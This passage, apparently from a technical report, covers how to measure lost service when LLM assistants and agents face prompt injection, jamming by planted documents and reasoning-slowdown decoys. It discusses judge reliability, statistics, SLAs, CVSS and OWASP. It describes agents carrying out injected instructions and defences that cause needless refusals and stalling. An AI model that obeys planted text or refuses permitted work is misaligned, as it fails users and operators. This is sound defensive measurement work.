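| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 52.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 92.5% | 69.3% | 57.5% | 52.3% |

The two scoring methods give different estimates of how much the attacks reduced service. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 22 points according to the judge and 9 according to the tests, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 23 and 5. Even without an attack, the judge passed many runs that failed the tests. Either the judge passes some bad work or the tests fail some acceptable work, and the averages aren't enough to tell which. Models refused in at most 1% of attacked runs, so an operator who counted only refusals would have missed almost all of the lost service.

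An agent can also complete the user's task when the attack succeeds. GPT-5 completed the task in 94.3% of attacked runs by the judge's count, and the attack succeeded in 26.3%, so both must have happened in many runs. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often carried out the injected instructions as if they were part of the job. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) accounts for this overlap with a "Safe-Useful Rate", the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task and the attack fails. When users asked coding agents to run a project's tests, the agents completed 68.7% of the tasks, but the Safe-Useful Rate was only 34.9%. Task completion alone is the better measure of availability, because the Safe-Useful Rate also reflects other kinds of harm, such as a stolen password.

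### Safe because it does nothing

An agent that stops at every suspicious page will rarely carry out an attacker's instructions, so its attack success rate will be low even if it often fails to complete users' tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector that aborted GPT-4o's run whenever it flagged something. Attack success fell to 8%, but the agent completed the user's task in only 21% of attacked cases, compared with 50% without the detector.

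Guards can reduce task completion just as much when nobody is attacking. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for cybersecurity, tested guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two attacks each. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but harmless tasks completed also fell, from 23 to 13 out of 32. Another guard cut successful attacks to 2 and still allowed 22 of the harmless tasks, a difference that measuring only attack success would miss.

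Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoDojo* that a low attack success rate is weak evidence for a defence when it comes from the underlying model. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so any defence added to that model looks nearly perfect. One such defence, DRIFT, reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack from 70.2% to 45.6%.

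The most extreme results come from Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*. Every task in this benchmark requires the agent to change its plan partway through and to follow a legitimate instruction in outside material, such as a request to log in before paying. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, a defence that fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, but it also completed no tasks with any of the four models tested. CaMeL had done well on AgentDojo, where only six of the 97 tasks need this kind of replanning. Real work probably falls between the two benchmarks, so an operator should measure a defence on its own users' tasks.

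Agents can also avoid attacks by hesitating. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out none of the attackers' goals under the default prompt, but in its logs it often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The researchers then told it that it had enough information and shouldn't ask for clarification. Li and colleagues added a similar instruction in *AgentDyn* because agents kept stopping for confirmation. Such instructions raise measured utility, but a user may well want an agent to check before it sends money. Testers should therefore give the assistant the same instructions it has in real use.

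Experimental limits can make an agent look safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest attack success rate in the *INFUSE* table, but Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to a cost cap that cut runs short and warn against reading it as robustness. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) excludes runs in which a phone agent never reached the planted text, so that incompetence doesn't count as safety. Shaw found that another benchmark's software had silently failed to deliver 39 of its 43 injected texts. An undelivered attack can't reduce utility, so testers should check the logs to confirm that the text reached the model before concluding that it did no harm.

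A good defence can also restore service. With *APEX* (2026), which checks each action before the agent carries it out, agents completed 75.5% of attacked tasks on one benchmark, up from 41.3% without it. Of the 813 user tasks that still failed across all its benchmarks, 597 failed although the defence had blocked nothing they needed. The paper reports that the undefended agent fails on most of the same tasks, which is another reason to keep a clean baseline.

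### Needless refusals

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a program. Strengthening a model's safety training can make it refuse more such requests.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two widely used test sets. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench has 80,000 harmless prompts that seem toxic. Since every prompt is acceptable, any refusal is an error. But a model with no safety training would get a perfect score, so researchers also test models on harmful requests. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored replies to two sets of harmful prompts, where a model should comply as rarely as possible, and two sets of harmless prompts, where it should comply as often as possible.

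These benchmarks measure a model's standing tendency to refuse, with no attacker involved. To measure an attack, a tester can run both kinds of request with and without the attacker's text. Suppose the results for 100 requests of each kind are:

| Condition | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 | 95 |
| Attacker's text added | 45 | 97 |
| Attacker's text and a defence | 8 | 60 |

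The attack causes 40 extra needless refusals. The defence removes most of them, but it also lets through 35 harmful requests that the assistant would have refused before the attack. A test with only harmless requests would have shown a nearly complete recovery.

Software that detects refusals can also misclassify replies. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if the embedding similarity between its opening and any standard refusal on a list exceeds 0.6. This probably avoids some of the trouble that Shafran and colleagues had with whole replies, but a reply that declines in its first line and then answers still counts as a refusal. On 913 OR-Bench prompts, the method gave refusal rates of 1.33% and 1.86% for two models, a difference of five replies. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that OR-Bench's detector worked only in English, and added French and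 German phrases from models' actual refusals instead of translating the English ones.

A fixed keyword list can be good enough for scoring. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) replaced its keyword list with a judge model, and the effects it measured changed by at most 1.2 points. The paper also reports that in 5% to 28% of the runs one benchmark scored as successful attacks, the agent had both used the harmful tool and refused. A scorer therefore needs a rule for runs that contain both.

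### How far to trust a judge model

Shafran and colleagues compared their judge with a person's verdicts on more than 100 replies, and the two agreed on over 90%. That sounds reassuring, but agreement can be high by chance if most replies are of one kind. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the judge and the person agree on 90% of replies, and each marks 85% of them as answered. They would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% by chance, so kappa is 0.61. If each marked half the replies as answered, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

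Nguyen and colleagues used kappa to measure how well their judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with human consensus on whether injected text had influenced an agent. It scored 0.53 and tended to miss compromised runs. A committee of three models from different companies scored 0.92, and individual people agreed with one another at 0.85. Agreement on usefulness may well be lower than these figures for detecting compromise, because people find usefulness harder to define.

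Judge errors distort the measured loss in a predictable way if they are equally common with and without the attack. Let a be the share of usable answers that the judge accepts and b the share of useless ones that it accepts by mistake. If the true success rate is p, the judge reports

$$p' = a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

so the measured loss is

$$L' = (a-b)(p_0-p_1)$$

If a grader marks 90% of correct answers as correct (a = 0.9) and 10% of wrong answers as correct (b = 0.1), a true fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% looks like a fall from 82% to 58%, or 24 points instead of 30. Random grading errors therefore make an attack look weaker than it is.

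The judge's errors may change under attack, however. If the attack produces fluent evasions that the judge accepts 40% of the time, the attacked score rises to 70% and the measured loss shrinks to 12 points. Noncommittal replies like the ones about "Hotel California" described earlier could cause this.

Language models used as judges can miss an attack that makes replies longer and emptier, because they tend to favor long answers. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained lists and padded them with reworded copies of the same items. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. Those models are now old, and newer judges may be less susceptible to padding.

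An attacker's text can also influence a model that judges the answers. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided judge models in AgentDojo because an attack that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. For each task, they wrote a program that inspects the agent's output and the final state of the mailbox, calendar or bank account. This works well when the task has a definite end state, but a program can't easily tell whether a summary is helpful.

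### Checks on the judge

The most important check is to have people label a sample of replies without knowing which ones came from attacked runs. The sample should include many replies from both attacked and clean runs, because the tester needs to estimate a and b separately for each condition. Labels from clean runs alone would not show how the judge scores evasive replies. The tester can then correct the measured rates, or drop the judge if its errors differ too much between conditions.

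Graded helpfulness is usually easier to measure with a blind paired comparison than with a scale. A judge, either a model or a person, sees the clean reply and the attacked reply to the same question, unlabelled and in random order, and picks the better one. Running each pair in both orders shows whether the judge favours whichever reply comes first. The tester should tell the judge to ignore length, and can check that this works by including a few padded replies.

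The attacker's text should also stay out of the judge's input. Shafran and colleagues' judge read only the question and the reply, so it could see text from the planted document only if the assistant repeated it. A judge that checks a reply against sources should get the clean documents or a reference answer. Judges of long agent runs are harder to protect, because the record of the run contains the injected text. A tester can remove the known injected text before scoring, then score a sample both with and without it to see whether it changes the verdicts.

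### A ten-point drop on 100 questions

Suppose an assistant gives usable answers to 90 of 100 questions on a clean system, and to 80 of a different 100 questions of the same kind under attack. The standard error of the difference is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{100}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}}=0.05$$

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side. The drop is therefore 10 points, give or take 9.8, so the true loss could be almost nothing or almost 20 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 384 questions in each group.

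Using the same questions in both conditions often helps. Let n be the number of questions, b the number that succeeded without the attack and failed with it, and c the number that did the reverse. Then

$$L=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad SE=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If an attack on 100 questions turns 12 right answers wrong and 2 wrong answers right, accuracy drops 10 points, with a margin of error of about 7. If it turns 20 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, the drop is the same but the margin is nearly 11, so the test can't rule out that the attack had no effect. Pairing therefore works best when replies to the same question are consistent.

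Running each question several times removes some of the randomness. *DIBench* does this, estimating a success rate for each question before averaging over questions. How much repetition helps depends on the attack. If every question has a 90% chance of success without the attack and 80% with it, running each one ten times per condition reduces the margin of error from 9.8 points to 3.1. But if the attack always makes the same ten questions fail and never affects the others, the margin of error is about 6 points however many times the tester repeats them, because the remaining uncertainty is about which questions users will ask. In that case, adding questions helps more than adding runs.

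Reusing tasks can also make published margins of error too small. *AgentDojo* reports a benign utility of 66.6% for Claude 3 Opus, plus or minus 3.7 points, which is the margin for 629 independent trials. But the benchmark has only 97 distinct user tasks, and counting each once would give a margin of about 9 points. In *INFUSE*, each model's clean score comes from 40 tasks, so Claude Haiku 4.5's 75% has a margin of about 13 points, and GPT-5's apparent gain under attack is well within sampling noise.

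The simple formula for a confidence interval fails when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. When Shaw tested GPT-5.6 Terra without any defence, one of 43 attacks succeeded (2.3%). The Wilson interval, which also suits small samples, gives a range of about 0.4% to 12%. Shaw calculated that reliably detecting even a fall from 60% to 35% would take 62 attacks per condition. Shaw therefore takes the lack of a significant difference between defences on that model as a sign that the test was too small.

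## Combining speed, completeness and usefulness in one measure

Separate averages for speed, completeness and usefulness don't show what share of requests got a usable answer. If 80% of replies arrive on time and 80% are useful, the share that are both can be anywhere from 60%, when no reply is both late and useless, to 80%, when the late replies are also the useless ones. An attack can therefore reduce the share of users who get what they wanted from 80% to 60% without changing either average.

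Barazandeh and colleagues worked out the size of the error for laboratory decisions, where a preset action replaces any answer that misses its deadline. If π is the share of valid answers, t the share of those that arrive on time, and v the average gain of an answer over the preset action, multiplying the averages overstates the delivered gain by

$$B = \pi\,t\,(1-t)\,(v_{\text{late}} - v_{\text{on time}})$$

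In their example, every answer is valid, the average gain is 0.2 and half the answers are on time, so multiplying the average gain by the on-time share gives 0.1. But if the late answers gain 0.35 and the on-time ones 0.05, the laboratory receives an average of only 0.025 per request. Scoring each request once, by what it delivered in time, avoids this error.

### One verdict for each request

For an assistant, a request succeeds only if its answer is usable. Each failure goes under the first of these tests that it misses:

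1. Late: the whole answer didn't arrive within the time limit for that kind of assistant.
2. Cut off: the answer arrived but is incomplete.
3. Refused: the reply declines to answer a request that the assistant should have handled.
4. Not useful: the reply is complete but doesn't do what the user asked.

The failed-transaction rate also counts requests that users would have sent without the attack and didn't, so these form a fifth group.

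This is one workable way to build the measure, not an established standard, and the order of the tests is a convention. A refusal that arrives after ten minutes counts as late, but with a longer time limit it would count as refused. Raising the limit can lower the total number of failures, but some failures only change groups, so the operator may see a jump in refusals that comes only from the new limit. It therefore helps to log every test that a reply fails, even though the count uses only the first. Testing for lateness and truncation first also saves money, because a timer and the finish status identify most of those cases, leaving fewer replies for the judge model, which makes errors.

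Requests the assistant ought to refuse need separate treatment. O'Reilly's *Constructing SLIs to Inform SLOs*, a guide for reliability engineers, divides good events by *valid* events and allows only a few exclusions. An operator could exclude harmful requests on that basis. But if it excludes every request its safety filter blocks, an attacker who triggers the filter on every request will not change the score.

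### Published measures that come close

Engineers have measured completion and completeness together since at least 1999, when Armando Fox and Eric Brewer proposed yield and harvest as measures for large systems, which Jalan summarises. Yield is the share of requests the system completes, and harvest is the share of the relevant data reflected in the response. If one machine in a cluster of 100 fails, the harvest drops to 99% while the yield can stay at 100%.

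*Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) defines goodput for language models to exclude errors, timeouts, late replies and replies blocked by a policy. *MAServeBench* (2026) applies the idea to systems of cooperating agents by counting whole tasks that finish on time, however many model calls each one takes. Neither definition accounts for the quality of the answers.

Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, adds quality. For a quality score q between 0 and 1, a delay L and a deadline D, the on-time quality is

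$$J_D = \mathbb{E}\left[q\cdot\mathbf{1}[L\le D]\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the answer meets the deadline and 0 otherwise. If q can only be 0 or 1, and unsent requests score 0, the measure equals the success rate used here. Zhang designed it for assistants that start work before the user has finished speaking, but its scoring rules also suit the measurement of attacks. For example, an assistant that quickly says "Let me think" gets no credit for an answer that arrives ten seconds later. Zhang also wants raw quality, timeouts and cost published alongside the combined score.

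The closest equivalent in attack research is the Disruption Success Rate that Steinberg and Gal used for robots, minus the rate without an attack. But it scores single decisions and has no time limit, so a robot that chooses the right action a minute late would still pass.

### An invented hour under attack

The numbers in this example are invented. A company runs a chat assistant, a document-search assistant and a set of agents. It normally expects 1,000 requests in an hour, but in one hour during an attack its users send 960.

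| | Chat | Document search | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected requests | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Requests received | 600 | 270 | 90 |
| Late | 4 | 40 | 18 |
| Cut off | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Refused | 3 | 60 | 10 |
| Not useful | 4 | 25 | 0 |
| Usable answers | 588 | 135 | 60 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 55% | 40% |
| Failure rate on a clean system | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Excess caused by the attack | 1 point | 52 points | 30 points |

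Of the 1,000 expected requests, 783 produced a usable answer, so the failure rate is 21.7%. The server returned a success status code for all 960 requests it received, so an uptime figure based on returned responses would be 100%.

Counting only the 270 searches that arrived, and not the 30 that people never sent, would lower the search failure rate from 55% to 50%.

### Subtracting ordinary failures

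Even on a clean system, 6 chats, 9 searches and 10 agent tasks would have failed, which is 2.5% of all requests. Subtracting them leaves an excess of 192 failures, or 19.2 percentage points. The chat assistant's excess is only 6 failures in 600 requests, which could easily be chance.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a ratio instead. It scores an agent's robustness to faults as

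$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right)$$

where the numerator is accuracy under faults and Acc₀ is accuracy without them. With usable answers in place of accuracy, chat scores 0.99, search 0.46 and agents 0.67. The ratio gives the proportion of the working service that survived, while the subtraction gives the number of requests lost. They can rank attacks differently. An agent that drops from 10% success to 5% loses only five points, yet half of what it could do is gone.

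Either figure can mislead without the clean failure rate, meaning the rate when there is no attack. Steinberg and Gal compared Qwen3-VL-32B with a copy that had its safety training edited out. Under a prompt that told the models to check audio warnings against the camera, the attack raised disruption by 36.9 points in the original and lowered it by 33.2 points in the edited copy. The edited copy was no more robust. Across the defensive prompts, it behaved disruptively in 65% to 95% of cases without an attack, so the attack had little service left to disrupt.

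### Other weights give other totals

The 21.7% total weights each request equally, so it mostly reflects chat, which was nearly unharmed. Giving the three assistants equal weight raises it to 32.3%. Weighting by the time each request saves can raise it further. If a chat answer saves a minute, a search two minutes and an agent task half an hour, the company expected to save 4,200 minutes and lost 1,542 of them, or 36.7%. Any set of weights gives a figure between 2% and 55%, the lowest and highest of the three rates, so reports should always give the separate rates alongside the total.

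Weights also affect how operators respond to an attack. *Cascade* (2026), a paper on scheduling requests, notes that missing the target on a request of 1,000 tokens is not the same as missing it on one of 128,000. It found that QoServe, a competing scheduler, met more of its targets by letting short requests go ahead of long ones. The company in the example could similarly switch off the agents to protect the other two services. This would add only six points to the request-weighted total, but everyone who relied on an agent would have no service.

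### Users, duration, effort and cost

The failure rate doesn't show how many people an attack affected. The 165 lost searches might belong to 165 people who each lost one, or to five analysts who lost 33 apiece. Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Meaningful Availability*, met this problem at Google, where the most active users of its office software were 1,000 times as active as the least active and so dominated any count of requests. They switched to user-uptime, which adds up time for each user u:

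$$\text{user-uptime} = \frac{\sum_u \text{uptime}(u)}{\sum_u \left(\text{uptime}(u) + \text{downtime}(u)\right)}$$

The time between two requests counts as uptime if the earlier one succeeded and as downtime if it failed. Gaps longer than a cutoff (30 minutes for Gmail) count as neither. Suppose someone asks an assistant questions at 10:00, 10:10, 10:25 and 10:40, and it refuses the middle two. Half the requests succeeded, but the service was down for 30 of the 40 minutes, so this person's uptime is 25%.

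Google's measure needs some adjustment for assistants. Jamming can affect a single topic, so it makes sense to calculate user-uptime by topic. Users may not notice a false refusal, so the operator should label each request by the four tests rather than by whether anyone complained.

Ten seconds of failure at the start of every hour adds up to six hours over a quarter. Hauer and colleagues regard that as a minor nuisance, because users can retry, but six hours in a row at peak time as a major outage. They distinguish the two by calculating user-uptime over time windows of many lengths. Jamming is more like the long outage, because retrying rarely gets past a planted document.

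Copies of the hostile text can remain in a conversation history or memory after the original is gone, so an operator should also record when the text entered the system, when somebody removed it, and when the failure rate returned to its clean level.

The record should also include the attacker's effort. The 192 excess failures would be more alarming if one edited web page had caused them than if the attacker had needed 50 planted documents and thousands of test queries. Useful details are the number of planted texts and queries to the target, the money spent, and whether the attacker had to know users' questions in advance.

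The last measure is the operator's cost per usable answer. *When Does Decomposition Help?* divides the cost of running the servers by the number of requests that met their time targets. Dividing by usable answers instead accounts for both the extra spending and the lost service. If the example's clean hour costs $200 and produces 975 usable answers, each costs about 21 cents. If the attacked hour costs $320 and produces 783, each costs about 41 cents, so the attack raises the bill by 60% and roughly doubles the cost per usable answer.

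### Judging a defence by total lost service

A defence can replace one kind of failure with another, so a fair test runs it on both clean and attacked traffic and counts every kind of failure in each. Suppose the company adds a filter that blocks any search whose retrieved documents look suspicious. These numbers are also invented, and each column covers 300 expected searches.

| | Attacked, no filter | Attacked, filter | Clean, no filter | Clean, filter |
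|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never sent | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Late | 40 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Cut off | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Refused | 60 | 125 | 2 | 17 |
| Not useful | 25 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Usable answers | 135 | 138 | 291 | 276 |

The filter cuts late answers from 40 to 5, but most of the requests that are no longer late are refused instead, so measuring delay alone would overstate its benefit. It produces three more usable answers in an attacked hour and 15 fewer in a clean one, so it increases the total number of usable answers only if attacked hours outnumber clean ones by more than five to one.

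The filter's apparent benefit depends on the baseline. With the filter, 54% of attacked searches fail. Subtracting the 3% that fail on the clean, unfiltered system gives an excess of 51 points, against 52 without the filter. Subtracting the filtered system's clean failure rate of 8% would give 46 points, but this would make the filter look better because it causes refusals even without an attack.

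More generally, let f₀ and f₁ be the failure rates on clean and attacked requests without the defence, and g₀ and g₁ the rates with it. If the defence adds failures on clean requests and removes some on attacked ones, it reduces lost service overall when the attacked share s of all requests satisfies

$$s > \frac{g_0-f_0}{(g_0-f_0)+(f_1-g_1)}$$

*PISmith* (2026) tested prompt-injection defences on a small Qwen3 model. Without an attack, average accuracy over 13 benchmarks was 74% with no defence, and 72%, 66% and 55% with three filters. The strictest filter, DataSentinel, cut the success of a standard injection attack from 85% to 12%, but lowered accuracy on clean traffic by 19 points. Even if every attacked request would otherwise fail, and the filter restored them all to its clean accuracy of 55%, it would increase lost service unless more than 26% of requests were under attack, and few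 operators face a rate close to that. The filter might still be worthwhile for preventing theft or fraud, which this measure doesn't count. The milder PIGuard lowered clean accuracy by only two points and stopped the same attack nearly as well.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules, on six open models. Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, was best at blocking unsafe requests. With Gemma-2-9B it blocked all of them, but it also fully refused more than half of a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording. SmoothLLM, which processes several altered copies of each request, used the most tokens, and this could delay answers. The study reports refusals, accuracy and token use separately and doesn't combine them into a total for lost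 service.

Detectors for slowdown attacks have a similar problem. In *ReasoningBomb* (2026), a detector that combined perplexity with a judge model raised no false alarms on two sets of harmless questions. Even with an added output check, it caught only 1.6% of the paper's own long-reasoning prompts, so it would add no refusals but prevent hardly any late answers. *OTora* (2026) notes that monitors that stop an agent when its reasoning grows too long need a tight threshold to limit the attack, but a tight threshold also interrupts legitimate work.

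*ChatInject* (2025) acknowledges that some operators may prefer a stopped agent to a hijacked one, and the attack success rate in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) scores a safe refusal favourably. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) is stricter and counts a defence as failed if it spots the injection but doesn't finish the user's task. Halting is often the right decision for an agent that makes payments, but it is still lost service, and counting it lets the operator see how much service is lost.

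### Attack, load, update or harder questions

In a live service, the failure rate can rise for reasons unrelated to an attacker. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in users' prompts, retrieved documents, the model and hostile use as possible causes of the same shift in behaviour. It recommends choosing a score, estimating its normal behaviour and raising an alarm when the score persistently departs from it. The operator can use the alarm to estimate roughly when something changed, but must investigate further to find out what.

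Model updates are easy to miss because providers don't always announce them. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives the example of March 2023, when developers reported that GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions differently. No update had been announced, and no production monitoring alert went off. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for over four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities behind it. The paper reports 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services. Its rule for reporting a change was strict, so smaller changes probably went unnoticed. A change in those probabilities doesn't mean that answers got worse, but the operator can compare its date with the start of the trouble.

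A shift toward harder questions can also look like an attack. Suppose an assistant fails 2% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. If the share of hard questions rises from 10% to 50%, perhaps because of year-end accounting, the overall failure rate rises from 3.8% to 11% even though the assistant works as well as before. Comparing failure rates within each type of question removes this effect, provided the types depend only on what the user asked.

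Rerunning some failed requests without the suspect text is the most informative step. The pattern of failures also helps. Mirkovic and colleagues drew each transaction as a bar from its start to its end, which made clusters of failures with a common cause stand out.

| Cause | Which requests fail | Rerun without the suspect text |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Those that retrieve it | Mostly succeed |
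| Heavy load | All kinds, mostly by being late | Succeed once the load drops, with or without the text |
| Model update | All kinds, from a particular hour | Still fail |
| Harder questions | The hard types | Still fail |

An attacker who overloads the server produces the second pattern, and the operator then has to check who sent the long requests. The operator may not be able to detect a decoy from the logs alone because, as *OTora* points out, an agent slowed by an attack can stay within the normal range for difficult tasks.

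Causes can also combine. Suppose a planted document was already in the store when the provider updated the model, and the old version is still available for testing. The operator replays the same searches four ways and finds these failure rates:

| | Without the planted text | With the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3% | 40% |
| New model | 9% | 55% |

The update alone adds 6 points and the text alone adds 37, which would bring the rate to 46%. The remaining 9 points appear only when both are present, perhaps because the new model is more cautious about the kind of claim the document makes. Those 9 points can't be divided between the attacker and the provider in a principled way. The operator can still use the table to choose a fix, because removing the document would lower the new model's failure rate from 55% to 9%, while going back to the old model would lower it only to 40%.

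## How contracts, severity scores and bug-bounty rules treat these failures

When an assistant stops giving usable answers, the operator's right to a refund from the company that runs the model depends on their contract. Whether the company fixes the cause depends largely on severity ratings and on bug-bounty rules, the terms on which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Most of these documents reflect something close to the narrow view of availability, in which a quick but useless reply is not a failure of the service.

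### What counts as downtime

Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified in June 2026, covers the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to Gemini models. Google promises 99.5% monthly uptime for most models, which allows 3 hours 36 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Downtime means "more than a five percent Error Rate" for at least five minutes in a row, and an error is a response with "HTTP Status 5XX", the codes servers return when they fail to handle a request. If uptime falls below 99.5%, customers can claim a credit that starts at 10% of the month's bill for the service.

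Refusals usually return a success code, so a planted document could make an assistant refuse every question for a month without any of that time counting as downtime under this rule.

An attack that overloads the servers could cause 5XX errors, but several exclusions might apply. Google doesn't count errors caused by factors outside its reasonable control or by abuse that violates the agreement, and the agreement doesn't make clear whether the abuse has to be the customer's own. It also excludes errors caused by a customer setting a shorter deadline than the server's default, so a customer whose software stops waiting for this reason while the model works through a decoy has no claim. The agreement doesn't cover requests that use Grounding with Google Search, a feature that adds search results to the model's input, although search results are an obvious route for planted text.

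The choice of error code can also affect who gets a credit. Pingoru's *Google incident · via Google Cloud* (2026), an outage-tracking site's copy of Google's report, describes a Gemini outage of almost two hours on 27 February 2026. Customers who had reserved capacity in advance received 503 errors, which are 5XX errors. Pay-as-you-go customers mostly received 429 errors, which mean that a limit has been reached and are not 5XX errors. According to Google's documentation, as quoted in a reply on the Google Cloud Community forum, customers who stay within the capacity they have bought receive a 5XX code where they might otherwise receive a 429, so the error counts toward a credit.

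That outage alone would not have earned anyone a credit under the June 2026 terms. It lasted 118 minutes, about 0.3% of February, which by itself would put uptime at 99.7%.

### Promises about speed and quality

Google promises a minimum speed only to customers with reserved capacity, and only for three Gemini 2.5 models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median speed must be at least 60 tokens per second in 99% of the month's five-minute intervals. Google measures this speed "from the first returned non-thinking token to the last", so time spent on hidden reasoning doesn't count. If a decoy keeps the model reasoning for nine minutes before it writes a 300-token answer in four seconds, the measured speed is 75 tokens per second, which is above the target.

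The agreement divides "generated output tokens" by that time and doesn't specify whether these include hidden tokens. If they do, a decoy would make the service look faster. Replies of 75 tokens or fewer don't count, which probably excludes many short refusals. The agreement doesn't cover answer quality.

According to the consultancy Redress Compliance, Microsoft promises 99.9% uptime for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Customers get a credit of 10% of the month's charge after 43 minutes of downtime and 25% after 7 hours 12 minutes. The firm's articles are inconsistent about speed. In one, it mentions a latency agreement for reserved capacity. In another, it writes that Microsoft does not promise latency, output quality or a prompt response from its content filter. Both could be right if the second article is about ordinary capacity.

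Providers have good reasons to avoid guaranteeing the quality of answers. The customer writes the prompts and chooses the documents, so the provider only partly controls the answers, and the two sides could disagree about each one. Defining failure by error codes avoids those disputes. But a customer that wants compensation for useless answers would need a contract that defines a test of usefulness and a baseline measured on clean inputs.

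### Applying CVSS to an assistant

Many companies rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. It rates a flaw's effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. The effect on availability can be:

- None, if availability is unaffected.
- Low, if performance drops or service is interrupted, but the attacker can't completely deny service.
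- High, if the attacker can completely deny service, or if a partial loss has a direct and serious consequence.

In version 3.1, when the effects stay within the component that has the flaw, the impact is

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42\left[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right]$$

where C, I and A are the effects on the three properties. Each is 0 for None, 0.22 for Low and 0.56 for High. The base score adds a number for how easy the flaw is to exploit and rounds the total up to one decimal place. For an attack that works over the internet, needs no account and isn't complex, but depends on the victim doing something (here, asking a question), that number is 2.84.

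A Low effect on availability alone therefore gives 1.41 + 2.84, which rounds up to 4.3. A High effect gives 3.60 + 2.84, which rounds up to 6.5. CVSS rates both scores as medium (4.0 to 6.9). The table scores four failures this way. Its ratings are judgements about how the definitions fit.

| Failure | Availability | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed: answers arrive several minutes late | Low | Performance is reduced | 4.3 |
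| Truncated: some answers are cut off | Low | Other requests still succeed | 4.3 |
| Jammed: the assistant refuses questions on one topic | Low | Other topics still work | 4.3 |
| Blocked: the assistant refuses everything one user asks | High | That user has lost the whole service | 6.5 |

The last two ratings depend on what the scorer treats as the affected component. If that component is the provider's whole service, a single blocked user is a partial loss and the rating could drop to Low. If it is a company's tool for questions about its own filings, jamming one important topic might count as a serious consequence and raise the rating to High. A slowdown can also be rated High if the server stops responding or if a late answer is dangerous, as it might be for a robot in traffic.

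Attacks on language models also don't work every time. A scorer who decides that the attacker can't succeed at will can rate attack complexity as high, which lowers the score from 4.3 to 3.1 and moves the flaw into the low band. The base score doesn't measure how many people lost service or for how long, so it can't replace the failure rates described earlier.

An attack that also damages integrity scores higher. If the blocked user's assistant fails because the attacker altered its stored memory, a scorer could add a Low integrity impact, raising the score to 7.1, which is in the high band. CVSS 4.0, released in 2023, keeps the three impact levels but rates the impact on the vulnerable system separately from the impact on other systems. A scorer could therefore use it to record the effect of a truncated reply that stops the next program.

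Some companies rate AI flaws on their own scales. Red Hat, which sells business software, rates a flaw as Moderate if an attacker could use it to cause "denial of service-like conditions on the model". That is broadly in line with the scores above.

### The OWASP category for excessive use

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a widely used list of the main risks in language model applications. The 2023 list had a category called Model Denial of Service. In the 2025 list, *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one run of the model. OWASP lists the consequences as denial of service, financial loss, model theft and service degradation.

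The wording fits a customer who floods a service with long requests. It fits a decoy in a web page less well, because the extra reasoning is excessive but the user sends only one ordinary question. It hardly fits a jammed assistant, since a refusal may use fewer tokens than the answer would have, so an operator who checks only for excessive consumption would miss jamming. Jamming fits better under prompt injection, a separate category on the same list, although text that only triggers a filter contains no instruction.

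### What bug-bounty programmes accept

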